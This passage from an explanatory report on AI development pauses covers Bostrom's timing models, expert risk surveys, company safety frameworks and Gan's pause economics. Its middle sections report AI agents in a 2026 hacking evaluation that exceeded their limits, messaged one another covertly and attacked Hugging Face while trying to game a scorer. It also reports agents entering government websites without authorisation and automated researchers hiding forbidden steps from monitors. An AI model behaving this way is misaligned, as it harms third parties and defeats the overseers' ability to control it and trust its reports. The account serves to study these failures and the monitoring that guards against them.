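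Sacks repeated the criticism on the day of Amodei's November essay. Leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). DeepSeek said the main training run for its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, cost $5.6 million. At that price, 10²⁵ operations would cost less than $20 million, which many start-ups can afford, while 10²⁷ would cost nearly $2 billion. On computing power alone, Sacks is right that the threshold would cover models well below the frontier.

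But the framework that Anthropic published in June had a financial condition as well as one on computing power. According to the business blog Digital Applied (2026), compulsory testing would apply only to developers that also had at least $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. A start-up below both amounts could train a model above 10²⁵ operations and still be exempt. OhmyNews quotes Sacks as saying that a firm that merely adjusts someone else's openly published model would "presumably" face the full rules. His conclusion depends on whether the bill kept the financial condition and whom it counts as the developer.

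Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Cimino missed the bill's central flaw, and he regards even the compromise behind it as unacceptable. The draft drew criticism both from someone who wants much stronger safety rules and from someone who wants fewer.

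Exempting small companies could also make AI less safe. A start-up with little revenue could buy enough computing power to train a dangerous model, or use a better method that needs less. Amodei would have models tested more strictly as they approach the frontier, whoever makes them. A small developer would then face the heaviest rules, and have to pay for the tests, just as it began to compete with the leaders. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by paying for the first tests.

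## What delay costs and what risk would justify it

If the AI held back by a pause would have saved lives, some people will die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting to avoid those deaths. His models mostly favour building superintelligence fairly soon, which surprised many people because he was one of the first academics to treat extinction from AI as a serious danger.

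Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, and leaves future generations for later work.

### Launching now or never

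The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, based on UN figures for life expectancy and median age. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in a given year. At that rate, people would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

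Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97 per cent threshold depends on how much people stand to gain. In the table, the first four thresholds are Bostrom's, and the last two come from applying his arithmetic to other assumptions.

| If the launch succeeds | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
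|---|---|
| People live 1,400 more years | 97% |
| People live 1,400 more years, each twice as good as now | 99% |
| People live 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% |
| People live 60 more years, each twice as good as now | 67% |
| One person in ten lives 1,400 more years and the rest live 40 | 77% |
| People live 1,400 more years, but value future years 3% less for each year they have to wait | 44% |

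The last row shows the effect of *discounting*, or caring less about things the further off they are. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice the ordinary one. Someone who would refuse a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for centuries of life may do so because they don't value the distant centuries very much.

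### How long to wait

Few people want to give up superintelligence for ever, so the more useful question is when to launch it. In Bostrom's second model, safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the safety gained in a year is worth more than the lives lost in it. The two balance when the risk has fallen to:

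*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after it (about 0.0007), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and *p*\* is about 19 per cent. A world that started with a 50 per cent risk should then wait 9.4 years for it to fall to *p*\*, while one that started below *p*\* should launch at once.

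The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
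| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long waits are best only when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little if the work is very slow, and very fast work soon removes most of the risk. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to go ahead immediately, despite an even chance that everyone dies.

Discounting at 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait in that case from nothing to 29 years. The best wait changes much less in the case where a 50 per cent risk falls by 10 per cent a year. It rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years with discounting, drops to 6.7 if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if people also value each extra year a little less than the one before. After 8.4 years, the remaining risk would still be about 21 per cent.

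### A pause just before the launch

So far safety has improved at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Researchers could then test the real system instead of weaker ones, and use it to help with safety research. He therefore divides time into a period before anyone has such a system and a pause between having it and fully deploying it.

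In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once it arrives, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for 3.6 months and then 25 per cent for a year, which together almost halves it. After that, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year and eventually by 2 per cent. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, about 9 months if it is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. If people could also shorten the first five years, they should do so unless the initial risk was very high, because they would reach the period of fastest safety progress sooner.

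Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it at scale. If tests can show how dangerous a system is, he would replace the fixed pause with a policy of launching when the results are good and waiting when they are bad. He adds that this works only if decision-makers act on the results.

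Bostrom's assumptions largely determine the recommended pauses. A pause of 3.6 months or 1.3 years ends exactly when one of the two fast stages does. Bostrom chose the lengths of those stages without measurements, so the recommended pauses are not evidence of how fast safety would actually improve.

His model also places all the risk at launch and none in having a superintelligence in the laboratory. That is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. If a system can escape during testing, the extra safety work is dangerous too, and hurrying towards superintelligence brings that danger forward. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt development well before superintelligence for much the same reason.

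Bostrom acknowledges another limit, that nobody can directly set the date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or exempt military work and push AI development into secret programmes. It might also become permanent if each new set of leaders found a reason to wait a little longer. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, since it ends when a rival catches up. He says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

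### What a year's delay costs in lives

A simpler calculation leaves out the 1,400 years. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would let 0.75 per cent of the population die. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

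The exact figure is slightly lower, because people who die during the delay would have survived only if the launch had succeeded. If *d* is the yearly death rate and the risk falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the delay breaks even when:

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *d* × (1 − *p*₁)

| Risk if launched now | Risk a year later must be below | Fall needed, as a share of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Impossible | More than all of it |
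| 2% | 1.26% | 37% |
| 5% | 4.28% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.32% | 7% |
| 20% | 19.40% | 3% |
| 50% | 49.62% | 0.8% |

No amount of safety progress would save enough lives to justify a year's delay for someone who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent, but a small improvement would be enough for someone who puts it at 20 per cent.

Assuming that superintelligence would save everyone gives the highest estimate of the harm from delay. If it prevented only half of deaths, the break-even figure would also halve, to about 0.38 percentage points. Counting every life equally also favours speed if superintelligence would cure diseases without stopping ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children, so more years of life would be lost per death.

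Bostrom's timing model assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which is more than three times too high for the next few years. He gets this figure by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. Putting the real rate of 0.75 per cent into his formula lowers the risk at which launching becomes worthwhile from 19 to 6 per cent, if the risk falls by a tenth each year. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime, but it would still be years rather than months.

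Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die during a year's delay, while someone who is 85 or has advanced cancer may not live to benefit from a later launch. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore call for an earlier launch.

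### Killing most people to save the rest

One of the sharpest objections arose from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says the risk of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. By the simple rule, it would then be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain if the remaining 3 per cent, or slightly more, went on to live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet the average lifespan is the same as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

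Bostrom replied that the simple rule shows only whether launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show what risk is acceptable. He added the later models partly because the rule ignores how benefits are shared and how much people value extra years. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good on average. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance but leave very unequal outcomes, and some people think that inequality matters in itself.

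The replies explain why someone could reject the massacre and still accept the gamble, but they don't make the gamble look any better. In one respect the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas a massacre that 3 per cent of people survived would leave about 250 million to have children and rebuild. The objection also applies to the later models, where the remaining risk at the best launch date is often around 20 per cent.

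In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Patients choose their own surgery, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to take the risk of advanced AI. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, since he thinks requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom's model doesn't measure what people would agree to either, only years and quality of life.

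### If medicine advances without superintelligence

Delay does less harm if doctors would find the cures anyway. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could make the best launch date considerably later. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because their risk of death over that time would be about the same as over 10 years now.

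He also models deaths falling suddenly to the level he expects after a successful launch, as soon as the capability arrives. In the scenario with five years to go and a starting risk of 50 per cent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths this much quickly, since new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

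Critics complain that he works out eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. In his main tables, the death rate stays constant until the launch. This matters for policy because a ban on superintelligence alone would leave medical AI below that level legal. The loss from such a ban is the number of people superintelligence would save but weaker AI would not, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

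### People who are not yet alive

Many people would accept a shorter life to protect their descendants. Bostrom considers this for relatives who are already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Concern for unborn descendants is not offset in this way, and Häggström points out that Bostrom's analysis excludes it.

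Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk is about 19 per cent. A population willing to give up a tenth of its life expectancy for their sake could wait 19.6 years, which would reduce the risk to about 6 per cent.

Bostrom replied to critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct or endorse its conclusions overall, but thinks it is one part of a plausible morality and worth studying separately. He also argued that real governments pay very little attention to people who might exist thousands of years from now. They do pay little attention to them, but they also plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades, and a government can ignore the far future while still caring whether humanity survives.

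Bostrom's own early work shows how much depends on this choice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live, including the enormous populations that could one day settle other galaxies. It argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than arriving at that future sooner. Delay wastes a vast amount of potential life, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a few years' delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, and the paper concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

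Waiting is still dangerous on this view, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the protection it could give from other threats, such as engineered pandemics. The calculation is like the one for lives, but with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of the yearly death rate. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is less than a seventh of the 0.75 percentage points needed when only present lives count.

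Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept an even higher risk. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delay tends to lower the total risk when AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and to raise it when AI is relatively safe. So counting future generations usually favours waiting, but not indefinitely.

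This view can also lead to extreme conclusions. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million human lives. Häggström was already uneasy that politicians might take this literally and use it to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. He worries that they could likewise use the new paper to justify taking almost any risk with future generations.

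### Jones's growth model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the danger of AI against money instead of years of life. He imagines an AI that makes people 10 per cent richer every year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year. People can switch it off at any time and keep what they have gained, and Jones asks when they should do so.

In Jones's model, each additional year of AI raises people's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of death. People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain. Jones starts from a ratio of six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because a second car matters less to them than the first, while staying alive matters as much as before.

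How quickly it rises depends on a number economists write as γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and the ratio rises by 0.1 a year. It takes 40 years to go from six to ten, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. Higher values of γ give very different answers:

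| γ | Welfare added by each doubling of consumption | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | After 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last doubling | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times higher | 2% |

Economists commonly use values throughout this range, so the model can't determine how much risk to take. But it does show that already being rich is a reason for caution. With a γ of 2, people should refuse any chance of extinction above 1 in 7, even in return for unlimited wealth.

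Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because each extra year of life loses less of its value than each extra increment of wealth. If the same people were offered unlimited wealth and lives twice as long, and valued each year equally, they could accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. Bostrom notes that tolerable risk also rises greatly in Jones's model once AI reduces mortality. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine, and people who expect AI to bring economic growth but no cure for ageing should accept far less risk.

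### What experts think the risk is

All these thresholds have to be compared with an estimate of the actual risk, and survey estimates vary widely. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the survey that Scher and colleagues cite, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated such risks for months.

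| Respondents | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes such an outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
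| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |

The researchers' average answers, between 14 and 19 per cent, were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. The medians are also inconsistent, because loss of control received a higher one than AI catastrophe overall, even though it is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Different groups answered the two questions, and few respondents can have had a firm number in mind. Both surveys predate the models of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face, so people might answer differently now.

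None of the questions matches Bostrom's, which is about the risk if someone launches superintelligence. A forecaster who gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, but only a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligence by then, may think that building it carries a 6 per cent risk. The researchers' answers could overstate the risk for Bostrom's purposes, because their questions included disempowerment, which people might survive, and his threshold applies only to deaths.

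Even allowing for these differences, every median in the table is far below 33 per cent, the strictest threshold for launching now rather than never. People who care only about those alive today, and who expect large medical benefits, should therefore want superintelligence eventually, unless their estimate of the risk is much higher than the typical expert's. Yudkowsky and Soares are an exception consistent with this reasoning, because they are nearly certain of extinction.

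With a γ of 2, Jones would accept a risk of about 4 per cent. That lies between the tournament experts' median estimate and the researchers', so his answer depends on which group's estimate is used. With a γ of 1, he would accept a risk far higher than any median in the table.

The case for a short delay depends on whether the superforecasters or the researchers are right about the AI risk. If the superforecasters are right, even perfect safety work could not save enough present lives to justify waiting a year. Someone who also counts future generations, and puts the other threats to humanity at 0.1 per cent a year, would need the delay to remove about a quarter of the AI risk. At the researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 per cent, that person would need it to remove only 1 or 2 per cent of the risk, while someone who counts only present lives would need it to remove between 7 and 14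 per cent.

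## Whether safety work can keep up

How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that. The nearest thing to evidence is the companies' record and some early experiments in which AI systems did safety research.

### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks, and twelve published them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks.

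A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 per cent if it covered the criterion moderately well, and 100 per cent if nobody could reasonably ask for more. One criterion asks a company to state the most risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths. A company that "may consider" an action scored lower than one that promised to take it. The researchers then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas:

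| Area | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice found in any framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Of the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33. Google DeepMind's scored 20 and Cohere's came last with 8. A typical company could triple its score by copying promises its competitors had already made, especially about governance, so neglect explains much of the shortfall. Seven of the frameworks, for example, did not provide for any internal audit.

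Other gaps are harder for companies to close by copying each other. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most frameworks described research the company hoped to do instead of protections it already had.

These scores measure companies' published safety policies, and a company may protect its models better than its policy says or ignore the policy altogether. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework had promised. SaferAI also deliberately set a demanding standard, and it helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers graded. The low scores therefore show that companies had published few commitments outsiders could hold them to,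 but not how dangerous the models were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It set tens of thousands of agents to work on 898 hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. Each agent was meant to work alone, without access to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

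Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly thought it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never built that check into its scorer. Some agents noticed that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

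According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected and calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adding that it "might be the last one we get".

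There is a strong case that safeguards failed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The people who handled a related breakdown in early July did not understand what this meant, and the company restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

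But OpenAI's account suggests that safety researchers had already developed methods that would have helped. The company monitored models' chains of thought during much of its training and internal programming work, but not during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If these findings are right, safety research had kept up with this danger, but the company had failed to apply it.

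OpenAI made both findings after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check them. For METR's own investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents were often unreliable.

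An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had responded effectively, and in May nobody did. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI slowed its work several times over the next two months. On 7 August it delayed Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, although Astra was not involved in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

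On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause applied to *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that calls for much stronger protection. The company said the new safeguards came at "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it judged that the run met its new safety and security requirements.

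Less than a month later, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." On 28 September the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also failed honesty tests.

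OpenAI has since assessed another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on the series continued in some form. Anthropic's delays in November were similar steps.

People can interpret each of OpenAI's decisions in two ways:

| Decision | Why it looks like failure | Why it looks like success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause in August | OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company | It gave up training time to fix the weaknesses |
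| Hold on the largest run until 28 August | The company alone decided when its safeguards were good enough | It restarted the run only after adding new requirements |
| Training pause in September | Agents had again gone beyond their instructions | OpenAI stopped its most advanced training, at a cost to itself |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | The new model still behaved badly after weeks of extra alignment work | Tests found the problem before customers had the model |

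The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safeguards can work, because a test found a fault and the company acted on it before release. But such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development.

The September pause is harder to judge. Either the agents entered the government websites before the August improvements and OpenAI was slow to find out, or they entered afterwards and the improvements were not enough. Frequent pauses could mean that pacing is working or that a company is losing control of its models. If safeguards are catching up, incidents should become rarer and less harmful over time, but two months at one company are too little to show a trend.

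### AI systems that do safety research

Safety work might keep up more easily if AI speeds it up too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this by asking AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, flattery and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

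For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If a model gives honest answers on 60 per cent of a test and training raises this to 80 per cent, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Closing half the gap on one test and 8 per cent on another gives √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20 per cent. A method that closes none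 of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so an agent could not succeed simply by making the model less capable.

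Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems people tried, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people could choose the problems and refine the methods that agents find.

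The experiment most relevant to future AI used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some relevant training, and a model that scores well on the ten behaviours can still have other faults.

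Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The researchers did not report any method from the cheating attempts as a success. The true rate could be higher, since this count includes only detected cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went further. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

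The main limitation is that an automated researcher needs something to measure. Before 2026, nobody had a standard test for whether thousands of isolated agents would organise an attack together. OpenAI has now built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure, so automated researchers could work on reducing that behaviour. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments much slower. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

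Much alignment research cannot be scored so easily. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is deliberately sabotaging the work. Suppose an AI uses a flawed test to conclude that its successor is safe, and human reviewers also trust the test. Repeating it would make everyone more confident without making the successor safer. That could be worse than no result, because the developer would stop looking for the problem.

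There is fairly good evidence that AI can speed up work on faults people already know how to measure. That evidence doesn't yet cover the faults that most worry supporters of restraint, which are hidden ones in systems more capable than their examiners.

### What extra time buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how the value of a pause depends on the productivity of safety research. Gan describes the danger as a monthly *hazard*, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during the month if they have not already lost it. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent, of losing control within the year.

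In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard of both present and future AI. Suppose the hazard is *h*₀ when a pause begins and research lowers it at a steady rate *r*. After *t* months, it is:

*h* = *h*₀ × *e*^(−*rt*)

If a hazard starts at 1 per cent a month and declines at a rate of 0.05 a month, it falls to about 0.55 per cent after a year. At a rate of 0.005, it only falls to 0.94 per cent.

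Waiting is also dangerous, because people go on using the existing models during the pause. A pause lowers the total risk only if the research removes more future danger than the waiting adds. Let *A* be the total hazard that still lies ahead if development continues without a pause. If developers resume the same path afterwards, the pause helps when:

*r* × *A* > *h*₀

The table applies this to an invented hazard of 1 per cent a month. The last column converts *A* into a probability.

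| Rate *r* at which research lowers the hazard | Hazard after a 12-month pause | Time needed to halve the hazard | A pause helps only if the risk ahead exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 a month | 0.94% | 11.6 years | 86% |
| 0.02 a month | 0.79% | 2.9 years | 39% |
| 0.05 a month | 0.55% | 14 months | 18% |
| 0.086 a month | 0.36% | 8 months | 11% |

The last row uses Gan's own rate, at which a month of research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan chose this rate to fit two guesses by the AI Futures Project, that AI development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe and that compulsory safety cases would reduce it to 40 per cent. Gan treats the safety cases as a 12-month pause. The model can't show that a year's pause would work this well, because it assumes this.

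Gan's model is more useful for comparing the timing of pauses. In the model, progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later pause reduces it further.

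Bostrom would pause just before deployment instead, and Gan tests a milder version of that idea. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, an immediate pause is best. Waiting becomes clearly worthwhile only if half the early lessons also stop applying to stronger models. In that case, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but waiting until then reduces the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

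### Three tests of a useful pause

A pause can lower the total risk and still leave some months too dangerous, or last so long that a rival takes the lead. Gan therefore assumes that regulators set a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay, and tests a proposed pause in three ways:

- The hazard must stay below the ceiling until the pause begins.
- It must stay below the ceiling during the pause, while existing models remain in use.
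- The pause must last long enough to keep the hazard below the ceiling after development resumes, but must not exceed the limit on delay.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 2 per cent a month, the present hazard is 1 per cent, and the leading country can pause for up to 12 months without losing its lead. Without a pause, the next generation of models would raise the hazard to 3 per cent. If *r* is 0.05, researchers would need ln(3/2)/0.05, or about 8 months, to cut that by a third and reach the ceiling. A pause of 8 to 12 months passes all three tests. If *r* is 0.005, the country would need to pause for 81 months and would lose its lead. If *r* is 0.05 but the next models would raise the hazard to 10 per cent, the pause would have to last 32 months, which is also too long.

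Gan's main scenario limits the delay to 12 months and the combined hazard from three companies to about 5 per cent a month. No simple pause meets both limits, because keeping later models below the hazard limit would take 17.2 months of research. A 12-month pause would still reduce the total risk to 15 per cent, so a pause can be well worth having even if it fails this test.

Under a stricter plan, the developer spends a year only on safety research, then resumes capability work with an eighth of its computing power and uses the rest for safety. By then, computing power has grown so much that an eighth is enough to develop models at the original speed. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, and no plan works if that figure is below 57 per cent. Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months, which few companies would accept unless the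 law required it.

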